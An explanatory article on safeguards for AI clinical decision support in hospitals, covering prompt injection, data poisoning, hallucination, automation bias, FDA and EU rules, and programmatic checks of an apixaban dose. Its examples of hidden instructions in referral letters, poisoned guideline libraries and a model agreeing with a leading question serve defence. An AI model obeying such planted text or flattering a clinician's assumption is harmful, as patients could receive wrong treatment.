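# Safeguards for AI-enabled clinical decision support in hospitals: inference, use-case and IT controls

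## What does a hospital decision support model do, and where can it go wrong?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice to help them decide on care. It draws on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on each patient. Some of the record is structured data, entered in fixed fields with known units or codes, such as laboratory values, weight, allergies and drug orders. The rest is free text, such as doctors' notes. Some CDS software follows rules that people wrote, while newer systems use models trained on data. Hospitals put safeguards around these models because a wrong answer can harm a patient and because the patient records they use are confidential.

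### Three kinds of decision support

The simplest kind of decision support is a fixed rule. A pharmacist or programmer writes a condition, and the software checks it. For example, the software shows a warning if a doctor orders penicillin and the patient's allergy field contains penicillin. Anyone can read the rule and work out why the warning appeared. It is just as easy to see what the rule will miss, such as an allergy that a nurse typed into a note but nobody entered in the allergy field.

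A predictive score estimates how likely something is. A familiar example is the score behind alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Developers train the model on past admissions with known outcomes. Training sets how much weight to give temperature, heart rate, blood counts and other measurements so that the combined score fits what happened to those patients. On the ward, the model turns the current patient's values into a probability, and the hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. With a threshold of 0.30, a patient at 0.35 triggers an alert and a patient at 0.25 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

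A score of this kind inherits the faults of its training data. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), cites analyses of sepsis and other risk models trained on skewed historical data. Such models may underestimate risk in non-white patients, who then get fewer alerts and later treatment. Accuracy can also fall after installation because of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to outcomes.

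The third kind is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A doctor asks a question in ordinary words, and the assistant answers from the patient's chart, including the notes. It could find the penicillin allergy that the fixed rule missed. But nobody can read the rule it followed, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

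### How many hospitals use it

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, with 2,203 hospitals in the sample and weights to make it represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some AI. Predictive AI was in use at 69%, and generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, at 77%. Some 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, the category that includes sepsis alerts. (That is slightly more hospitals than reported using predictive AI at all, so respondents evidently did not all draw the categories in the same place.)

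The 77% figure is a poor estimate of how many hospitals use an LLM for treatment advice. The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise charts for nursing handover. Clinical decision support was at 54%, but the survey form had a single box for both predictive and generative tools.

The share of US hospitals using generative AI integrated with the EHR nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe a larger increase, calling 77% more than double the 2024 rate. That comparison overstates the growth because the 2024 figure, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), counts only integrated tools, while the 77% is not limited to them.

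### One request, from the chart to the order

In an invented example, an 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, and a high value suggests that they are working poorly. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke by allowing clots to form. The doctor wants to start apixaban, a drug that reduces clotting, and asks the hospital's LLM assistant for a dose. The assistant suggests 5 mg twice daily, which is too high for this patient.

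The request begins when the doctor types a question into the EHR with the patient's chart open. Errors can enter here, before any model runs. The weight field may still show 71 kg from three years ago, or the doctor may have the wrong chart open. No later step will correct either error unless something compares the entry with another source.

Next comes retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents or record passages and the LLM answers from them. For this question it should fetch the age, the current weight, the latest creatinine and the hospital's guideline on anticoagulants. It may instead return an old creatinine of 1.1, or leave the weight out. An attacker who can edit the guideline library can plant a false dose there, which is one form of data poisoning: the corruption of training, tuning or reference data that changes what a model says or does.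 Retrieval can leak as well. If the search runs with wider access than the doctor has, it may return records that the doctor has no right to see. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of medical LLMs, puts permission failures in RAG among the three areas where leaks of protected health information are most common, alongside prompt injection and a lack of openness from vendors. (Protected health information, or PHI, is identifiable health information covered by the US privacy law HIPAA.)

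The system then builds the prompt by joining the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the doctor's question into one text. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an instruction its operator did not intend. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document the model reads. For example, a referral letter could contain a line in white type, invisible on the page, telling the model to ignore kidney function. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) lists the likely sources of such text in a hospital: clinical notes, intake forms that patients fill in, faxes, PDFs and records from elsewhere. The prompt also contains the patient's data, which leaves the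 hospital with every question if the model runs on a vendor's servers.

Inference is one run of a trained model, which takes an input and produces a prediction or text. The answer may be wrong even if the prompt is perfect and includes the patient's age (82 years), weight (58 kg) and serum creatinine (1.9 mg/dL). *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination broadly, as output that is factually incorrect, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. The apixaban answer fits this definition, even though the model didn't invent a drug or a study.

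Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven kinds of task. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved from 87.6% to over 97% when prompted to reason step by step. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are a weak guide to a current assistant, and the causes of the errors probably matter more. Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, and fewer to gaps in knowledge. For example, a model can contain the right dosing rule and still fail to apply it to the patient in the prompt.

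An attacker may also have corrupted the model before the hospital installed it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes such attacks from those that exploit a model already in use. A hospital that buys a finished model has little direct view of the earlier attacks.

The risk from a model's output also depends on where the output goes. On a screen, "5 mg twice daily" is a suggestion. If that dose is wrong and the software copies it straight into order entry, the error becomes part of the record, where the next clinician or model will read it. The output may also reveal another patient's details if retrieval fetched the wrong passages. Assistants that can operate other programs are open to further attacks. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists malicious results returned by those programs and attacks that use retrieval to extract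 data.

In the last step, the doctor accepts, changes or rejects the dose. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Joyce and colleagues link overreliance on LLM tools to their authoritative outputs, which sound equally confident however uncertain the underlying answer is. They also explain that a mistake at this step may stay hidden because patients and families, who are often the first to notice harm, rarely know that an AI tool was involved. If the apixaban patient bleeds three weeks later, the incident report may describe a prescribing error without mentioning the assistant.

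### Three classes of risk

A 2026 review in *Nature* by Clusmann and colleagues sorts the risks of LLMs in health care into three classes by where they come from. EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre where several of the reviewers work, lists the classes in its summary, *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026).

Security risks include poisoned training data, prompt injection and IT weaknesses that expose patient data or disrupt systems. In the summary's example, a hidden instruction leads a model to miss a tumour plainly visible in a tissue sample. Model-inherent risks arise without an attacker and include hallucinations and answers skewed towards what the user seems to expect. Human-AI interaction risks arise when a confident answer encourages automation bias or confirms what the clinician already believed, and when long or complicated exchanges make the answers less reliable.

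All three classes of failure can produce the same wrong dose for a patient, such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". The model may have followed a hidden instruction in the referral letter, made a reasoning error, or agreed with a doctor who asked "5 mg twice daily is right, isn't it?" and then took the agreement as confirmation. The doctor cannot tell which of these happened by looking at the answer. A filter for hidden instructions would help only in the first case, but checking the dose against the patient's record could catch the error in all three, provided that the record is right.

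A hospital's safeguards don't cover every use of AI by its clinicians. For example, a check inside the hospital's assistant has no effect when a doctor types a question into a public chatbot on their own phone. EKFZ for Digital Health describes this kind of "shadow use", in which clinicians use LLMs informally, often with no official protection. Arnett, in the trade magazine *24x7*, reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranks misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, and that some health systems have built secure internal chatbots.

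### Three groups of safeguards

The safeguards fall roughly into three groups. Inference controls act on the model's inputs and outputs when it runs. Use-case controls depend on the clinical task and include limits on permitted uses and users, checks against the patient record, and human review. IT controls are in the surrounding systems and include access rights, network separation, data-loss prevention (software that blocks sensitive data from going where it should not), logs, version control and a way to shut the model down.

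| Safeguard | Group | Overlap with another group |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permitted uses and users | Use-case | IT: login rights enforce the limits |
| Checks of the advice against the record | Use-case | Inference: a program can run the check on every output |
| Review by a clinician or pharmacist | Use-case | None |
| Monitoring of inputs and outputs, including for drift | Inference | IT: monitoring depends on logs |
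| Tests and filters for hidden instructions, including red teaming (authorised attempts to make the system fail) | Inference | IT: narrow access rights limit what a successful injection can do |
| Checks on the origin and integrity of data, against poisoning | IT | Inference: odd outputs may be the first sign |
| Data-loss prevention | IT | Inference: the software inspects prompts |
| Access rights, network separation and logs | IT | None |
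| Version control, rollback and shutdown | IT | Use-case: clinicians help decide when to stop |

This grouping is convenient but is not an established standard. Other papers group safeguards differently. The privacy review, for instance, sorts defences into data, model, application and infrastructure layers. The grouping used here is useful mainly because different people in a hospital tend to be responsible for each part. Pharmacists and doctors can say which doses need a second look, and the security team can say who may edit the guideline library. Where the parts overlap in the table, each side may assume that the other is responsible.

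### The HSCC guide of May 2026

Many of these safeguards appear in a guide that the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) published in May 2026. The HSCC is a coalition of private organisations in American health care that advises the government on threats to the sector. A task group within its Cybersecurity Working Group, which has almost 500 members, produced the guide. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, Bill Reid of Google and Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health led the work, and contributors included people from hospitals and suppliers such as Philips and BD.

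The guide is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, use "is not required", and following it does not guarantee compliance with any law. In the guide, "must" marks a baseline requirement, "should" a strongly recommended practice and "may" an optional enhancement. Even a "must" therefore binds nobody until a hospital adopts the guide and turns each "must" into an enforceable rule, as the HSCC asks. For example, data-loss prevention software "must" inspect prompts on their way to external AI services, high-risk systems "should" undergo red teaming, and a large health system "may" set up a dedicated AI ethics board. Many other entries are commands without any of these words, such as the one to separate the training, testing and deployment environments, so a hospital has to decide how binding those are.

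The guide is about cybersecurity and covers clinical safety only where the two overlap, so it covers IT controls in more detail than whether an apixaban dose suits a patient. Its authority comes from agreement among experienced practitioners and suppliers about good practice. A "must" in the guide is therefore good evidence that they consider a measure basic, but much weaker evidence that the measure works.

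## What should the model be allowed to do, and who must check its advice?

A hospital starts with an intended-use statement, a short document that defines the task, the patients, the users and what the software may do with its answer. If an assistant may answer any question about any patient, nobody can test it, because the answers it has to get right can't be specified in advance. The statement also affects how much review each answer needs and whether the law treats the software as a medical device.

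### Writing an intended-use statement

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes an intake form for this purpose. The sponsor of a new tool fills in the intended use and users, the clinical impact, the data the tool reads, the systems it connects to, how independently it works and how it could fail. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists further items, including the patient population, the required inputs with plain instructions for obtaining them, and a notice to the user when an input is missing or corrupted. Neither list has a separate line for forbidden uses. A hospital should add one, because doctors in a hurry will use the tool in ways the sponsor did not foresee.

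The apixaban assistant's statement must fit the drug's US label. The usual dose in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily, reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three features: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. The 82-year-old in the example has all three. A statement for this assistant might read:

| Item | Apixaban assistant |
|---|---|
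| Task | Suggest a starting dose of apixaban to prevent stroke, and show the label passage behind it |
| Patients | Adult inpatients with atrial fibrillation and no mechanical heart valve |
| Users | Doctors with prescribing rights and ward pharmacists, after training on the tool |
| Required data | Age, weight measured during this admission, creatinine from the last 48 hours, current drug list; the screen shows each value with its date |
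| Missing or old data | No dose; the assistant names the missing item |
| Excluded uses | Treating existing clots, patients on dialysis, active bleeding, switching from another anticoagulant, questions from patients |
| Permitted actions | Read the open chart and the approved anticoagulant guideline; display text |
| Forbidden actions | Write or change orders, open other charts, send messages |
| Review | The prescriber enters the dose by hand, and a pharmacist checks it against the record before the patient takes the first tablet |

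Some of these entries are judgement calls. A 48-hour limit on creatinine will cause refusals for stable patients who had no blood test that week, while a six-month limit would accept the old value of 1.1. Too many refusals are also risky, because a doctor who gets no answer may ask a public chatbot instead.

The hospital also needs a way to enforce the statement. An LLM that isn't given the patient's weight can still recommend a dose, even if its standing instructions tell it to refuse. It is safer to have an ordinary program check the required fields before the model runs. The same program can block the request if it finds a dialysis order. It can't catch exclusions that appear only in free text, such as a nurse's note that the patient has been bleeding since the morning. For those, the hospital still depends on the doctor knowing the tool's limits.

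### Risk tiers and autonomy levels

The guide turns the intake form into a risk score. The hospital gives the tool 0 to 3 points on each of five items and adds them up. A total of 0–4 is low risk, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–15 critical. The apixaban assistant might get 3 for its direct effect on patient safety, 2 for shaping the decision, 1 for autonomy, 2 for using PHI and 1 for a possible difference in accuracy between patient groups. Its total of 9 would make it high risk.

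One point less on any item would lower the rating to medium. Two careful committees could easily disagree by a point, so a total this close to a boundary is weak grounds for choosing either level. Adding the points also lets a low score for autonomy or data offset a high one for patient harm. Elsewhere in the guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists dosing and sepsis prediction as high-risk uses outright. A hospital would do well to treat the ratings on that list as minimums, using the score to raise a rating but not to lower it.

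The guide's template policy attaches duties to four tiers:

| Tier | Typical system | Review before and after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Makes direct clinical decisions, affects life safety or falls under FDA regulation | Full assessment, committee approval, continuous monitoring, annual reassessment, incident plan |
| High | Influences clinical work and uses significant PHI | Comprehensive assessment, committee review, periodic monitoring, "biannual" reassessment |
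| Moderate | Automates administration with limited PHI | Standard assessment, department review, annual reassessment |
| Low | General office tool without PHI | Light assessment, entry in the inventory, standard IT controls |

(If "biannual" means twice a year, a high-risk system gets reassessed more often than a critical one. If it means every two years, it gets reassessed less often than a moderate one. A hospital that adopts the template should write in a date.)

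At every tier, decisions that affect care must involve clinicians with real authority, not just an advisory seat on the committee. In a hospital with fewer than 200 beds, an existing quality or compliance committee can take on this role. The guide also requires a hospital to reach the fourth of five levels of governance maturity, with tracked metrics and periodic audits, before it uses high-risk systems, which is a demanding requirement for a small rural hospital.

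The five autonomy levels describe how much the software decides without a person. At Level 1, it supports a human decision, as a clinical alert does. At Level 2, it carries out a complex task, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist, and a person must approve the result. Level 3 software makes decisions within set bounds while someone supervises and can step in. Level 4 software acts alone and refers only exceptional cases to a person. Level 5 has no human oversight, and the guide describes it as theoretical in clinical care.

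The apixaban assistant is Level 2 because it reads the chart and works out a dose that the doctor must approve. But the level doesn't measure what the software can do. The Health Sector Coordinating Council points out that a Level 2 system with access to other programs may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system without it. If the assistant could place the order itself and a pharmacist reviewed it an hour later, it would be Level 3 or above under the guide, because the review would come after the action.

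The guide lists actions that software should take only with a person's prior approval, including changing the patient record, submitting an order, altering a treatment plan, writing to a patient and opening records beyond the immediate case. A critical system needs approval for every such action. A high-risk system needs approval for categories of action, with each action logged, and a medium-risk system may carry out routine actions that staff approved in advance. Under this scheme, even a high-risk assistant could place several orders under one approval. A hospital might reasonably require stricter approval for anticoagulants.

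### When US law treats the software as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA has since explained several times how it interprets this exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, covers the guidance of 6 January 2026, which replaced the 2022 version. A corrected version, dated 29 January, is now current. Another law firm's review, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), finds that the January revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulation.

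Software falls outside device regulation only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
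3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The apixaban assistant meets the first two criteria because it reads a creatinine result, which counts as medical information. It would fail if it used a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which counts as a pattern.

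The third criterion is harder to meet because the FDA reads it as covering lists of options, not a specific treatment output such as "2.5 mg twice daily". There are two ways around this. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, although this is a stated intention and not a formal exemption. The agency's examples of software outside device regulation also include software whose recommendations on a prescription drug agree with the drug's current approved label. An assistant built to apply the apixaban label fits that example fairly well.

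For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data it relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing the patient's own data and any gaps in it. A hospital that builds its assistant on a general-purpose LLM can supply little of this about the model itself, but the agency accepts other approaches if they allow independent review. For this task, a doctor who sees the patient's age, weight and creatinine next to the label's rule can check the dose without knowing anything about the model. The doctor has no comparably quick way to check a diagnosis drawn from forty pages of notes.

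A small change in a tool's purpose can change how the FDA treats it. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary record data can avoid enforcement, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device that the FDA will focus on. A sepsis alarm is also a device. Users of the 24-hour prediction or the sepsis alarm have too little time to examine the reasons behind it, and the FDA notes that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent. The apixaban assistant would also become a device if the hospital offered it to patients, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

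The FDA does not examine software that falls outside device regulation before it is sold, so that status is not evidence of accuracy, and the hospital has to check the software itself. The guidance is not binding, and the statute lets the government bring a product back under regulation if it finds serious health consequences reasonably likely.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law has no such exclusion for advice that a doctor can review. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by an outside body, and the AI Act classes AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk. An apixaban assistant that a US hospital could buy without a regulator's review would probably be a high-risk system in Germany.

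Article 14 of the Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The Act sets no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, but the instructions for use must include the system's accuracy figures. Robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies in the input, such as a weight entered in pounds. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

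The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, so it applies to most decision support.

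### Silent trials

Before a model starts advising clinicians, a hospital can run it on live data and store its output without showing it to them. This is a silent trial, or "shadow mode" in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, which suggests one after a major update where the risk justifies it. The case for a silent trial before first use is at least as strong, since the hospital knows least about the model then.

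To test a sepsis model this way, the hospital has it score every patient each hour while staff treat patients as usual. After some months, analysts compare the scores with what happened to the patients. They learn whether the data feed works, how often values are missing and how many alerts each threshold would have produced. They can also measure the model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, which they cannot get from a vendor's study.

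Treatment weakens the comparison because it changes outcomes. Suppose the model gives a patient a high score, and an hour later a doctor who hasn't seen the score starts antibiotics. If the patient recovers before meeting the definition of sepsis, the analysts count a false alarm, although the model may have been right.

A silent trial of an LLM assistant needs a source of questions, since nobody is asking it any. The hospital could have a program ask the assistant a standard question about every new apixaban order and compare the answers with the doses that pharmacists approved. Where they differ, someone has to review the chart, because the pharmacist may have been wrong. Standard questions are easier than real ones because they have no typing errors and aren't leading.

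The smaller the silent trial, the higher the rate of dangerous errors it could miss. If the assistant answers 300 questions without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is then roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. At 5,000 questions a year, that would be 50 dangerous answers. The hospital must also decide before the trial what to do if an answer reveals a real mistake in a patient's treatment, and someone should read the answers soon enough to act on them.

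A silent trial cannot measure a model's effect on clinicians, because they never see the output. A model that is 97% accurate in a silent trial may still do harm if doctors accept the 3% of outputs that are wrong without checking them, or it may have no effect if doctors ignore it.

### Does a clinician's review make the advice safe?

Both the US exclusion and the EU duties rely on a person to examine the advice and reject it when it is wrong. The FDA divides the errors of automation bias into errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

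Omissions were the larger problem in the most detailed study of harmful advice so far, *First, do NOHARM*. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built its benchmark from 100 written consultations, across ten specialties, in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. They made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the answer. They also listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 for benefit against harm. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most extreme rating.

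The study's main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four commercial RAG tools. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. The RAG tools had the lowest error rates. All the systems did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed, although the RAG tools' performance fell less.

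Wu and colleagues describe these percentages as scores on a selected set of cases, not rates of real events, so they don't mean that up to a quarter of patients would come to harm. Another LLM graded the answers. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. Doing nothing scored worse than every model, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The cases came from outpatients, so they are a loose guide to hospital wards. The paper is a preprint, since expanded to include tests from 2026, and lists no journal, so readers can't assume it has been peer reviewed.

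Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. A doctor who checks an apixaban dose of "2.5 mg twice daily" against the label will find it correct, but the check won't reveal that the assistant failed to mention a new antifungal drug that raises apixaban levels.

The same paper reports a randomised trial with 101 US physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to the LLM GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below those of the leading models working alone. Some physicians did not use the AI, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Adding everything it suggested to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either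 the plans they submitted or the AI's answers to them.

So these doctors trusted good advice too little. The study doesn't show whether they would have caught bad advice, because Wu and colleagues didn't plant any. The scoring also favours complete plans, which rewards anyone who adds suggestions.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice affects diagnosis. They randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered, and the other got a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage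 points. The age of the model hardly matters here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore the recommendations and use other sources. These conditions did not protect them, though they are close to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, which is oversight by people who know about automation bias and can override the system. The trial was small and used written cases with no patient to examine, so the 14-point effect may not carry over to a ward.

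The results of the two trials are consistent once we account for how often the advice is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors choose the wrong dose in 5% of cases when working alone, 1% when given correct advice, and 50% when given wrong advice. If the assistant is wrong in a share *w* of cases, the overall error rate is 0.01(1 − *w*) + 0.50*w*, which is below 5% when *w* is under about 8%. An assistant that errs in 2% of cases would reduce the error rate to about 2%, even though doctors accept half of its mistakes. In the Pakistani trial the advice was wrong half the time, which suits an experiment on automation bias but provides little evidence about the net effect of a good assistant.

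The average also doesn't show which patients are harmed. If the assistant's mistakes fall mostly on frail patients with poor kidney function, those patients may be worse off even as the hospital's overall figure improves.

Hospitals can try to improve review through screen design, for example by asking for the clinician's own judgement before showing the AI's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that compared this order with the reverse. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician went first and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

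That result is encouraging for the comparison step but rather discouraging for having the clinician go first. But this trial didn't plant wrong advice either, so it didn't test the main reason for that order, which is to protect against wrong advice. A trial that planted errors and randomized the order would be more informative for a hospital than another measurement of average accuracy.

The other common proposal is to show the clinician the evidence, and the fourth FDA criterion depends on this. It probably helps most when the evidence is short and the clinician can verify it on the spot, as with the three values and the label rule for apixaban. But a busy doctor who sees a list of ten citations may take their presence as proof that the advice is correct. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations, so the retrieval tools' good scores are not evidence that showing sources improves review.

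A second model can also review the first model's advice. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's answer, results improved on average if the last model in the chain was strong. Reviewing a different model's work beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points, but some combinations did worse than the best single model. Two models may also miss the same errors, and neither will catch a patient weight that is wrong in the chart.

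The pharmacist is probably the most useful second reviewer for the apixaban order, provided that the review is independent. It is independent if the pharmacist works out the dose from the patient's age, weight and creatinine before the screen shows the order. A pharmacist who first reads "5 mg twice daily, suggested by the assistant, accepted by the doctor" already has two reasons to agree. Working out the dose first takes longer, so a hospital would have to reserve this check for drugs where a wrong dose can kill.

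## How can the model's advice be checked against the patient's record?

A pharmacist on a busy ward may not have time to work out every dose before seeing the order. A program that doesn't use AI can do part of this job almost instantly for every answer the model gives. It takes the dose from the model's answer, reads the patient's age, weight and creatinine from the record, calculates the dose using the rule on the drug's label, and compares the two. Most of the difficulty is in getting the answer into a form the program can read and finding the right entries in the record.

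### Making the model answer in fixed fields

A program can't reliably find the dose in a paragraph of prose. "Start 5 mg twice daily, though 2.5 mg would be reasonable at her age" contains two doses, and a search for numbers would return both. The hospital can instead make the model fill in an output schema, a fixed list of fields with permitted types, units and values. A schema for the apixaban assistant might look like this:

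| Field | Permitted content | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | An entry from the hospital's drug list | Apixaban |
| Reason | One of the listed indications | Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation |
| Dose and unit | A number, in mg | 5 mg |
| Frequency | Once or twice daily | Twice daily |
| Values used | Age, weight and creatinine, with units and dates | 82 years; 58 kg, today; 1.9 mg/dL, yesterday |
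| Unable to answer | The name of the missing item | (blank) |

The last field gives the model a way to decline. Without it, the only answer that fits the schema is a dose.

One way to enforce a schema is to let the model write freely and reject whatever doesn't fit. Spivey and Huang (2026), in *Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols*, put a small open model with 4 billion parameters behind such a gate. They ran it on 256 synthetic tasks with three forms of evidence, 768 runs in all, and the gate accepted nothing. It rejected 369 answers because a program could not parse them and 399 because they broke the schema. The gate did its job, but an assistant that never gets an answer through is no use on a ward. (This is a company preprint about one small model, and a larger one would probably do better.)

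The other way is to use software that lets the model write only text that fits the schema. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) did this in a system that checks clinical text against the record. If an answer was still malformed, the software returned it to the model for correction.

Neither method makes the content right, since "5 mg twice daily" fits the schema even when that dose is wrong for the patient. The program also shouldn't calculate from the values the model reports, because they may be wrong too. It has to compare them with the record. The screen should show the dose from the checked field, because the model's explanation could still contain a different one.

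### Reading the record and returning advice

Most modern record systems can share data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides the record into small typed units called resources. One resource holds the patient's date of birth, and another holds a drug order. The resource for a laboratory result contains a code for the test, a value, a unit of measurement, a time and a status. For example, the checking program requests the patient's latest creatinine and receives a value of 1.9 mg/dL, timed at 06:40 yesterday and marked final. The status matters because the laboratory may have withdrawn a result after a mix-up of samples.

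A companion standard, CDS Hooks, governs when the program runs. At set moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart or is about to sign an order, the EHR sends the context to an outside service. The service returns "cards", which the EHR displays as a message, a link or a suggested change. A card can be marked "critical", but the EHR will stop an order only if it has been configured to.

Hospitals should test what the doctor sees when the service fails to respond. If the EHR continues without showing a card, the doctor cannot tell an unchecked dose from one that passed the check.

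### The apixaban dose, step by step

The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, confirms the rule that lowers the dose when a patient meets two of three conditions. It applies to atrial fibrillation without certain heart valve problems. As a formula,

*n* = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL],

where each bracket counts 1 if true and 0 if false. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily if *n* is 2 or 3, and 5 mg twice daily otherwise. For the 82-year-old patient, the check goes as follows:

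1. The program reads the model's answer: apixaban, for atrial fibrillation, 5 mg twice daily.
2. It fetches the date of birth, the latest weight and the latest creatinine, with units and times.
3. It confirms that the weight is from this admission, that the creatinine is under 48 hours old and that both have the expected units.
4. It applies the rule. All three conditions hold, so *n* is 3 and the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.
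5. It compares 5 mg with 2.5 mg, blocks the suggestion and shows the doctor the three values beside the rule.

The block works whatever caused the model's error, because the program doesn't use the model's reasoning. If a one-line formula gives the right dose, the hospital could instead use the formula to calculate it and use the LLM only to interpret the doctor's question and explain the result.

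The formula is safe only for the patients it covers. For treating an existing clot, the label's dose is 10 mg twice daily for a week and then 5 mg twice daily, with no reduction for age, weight or creatinine. A program that ignored the reason for treatment would block the correct 10 mg dose and suggest 2.5 mg instead.

The right dose also depends on the patient's other drugs. Some antifungals, such as itraconazole, raise apixaban levels, and the label halves a 5 mg dose for patients who take them. Patients already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. If the 82-year-old were on itraconazole, the program would also need to read the drug list so that it could block 2.5 mg too.

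### Old, missing and misread values

The record in the earlier example had two possible faults, a three-year-old weight of 71 kg and an old creatinine of 1.1. They affect the check unequally. In the table, the patient is 82 and the assistant suggests 5 mg.

| Entries in the record | Rule without a date check | Rule with a date check |
|---|---|---|
| 58 kg today; creatinine 1.9 yesterday | Blocks 5 mg | Blocks 5 mg |
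| 71 kg three years ago; creatinine 1.9 yesterday | Blocks 5 mg | Blocks 5 mg and requests a new weight |
| 71 kg three years ago; creatinine 1.1 eight months ago | Passes 5 mg | Withholds any dose and requests both values |
| 58 kg today; no creatinine | Depends on how the program handles a blank | Blocks 5 mg and requests a creatinine |

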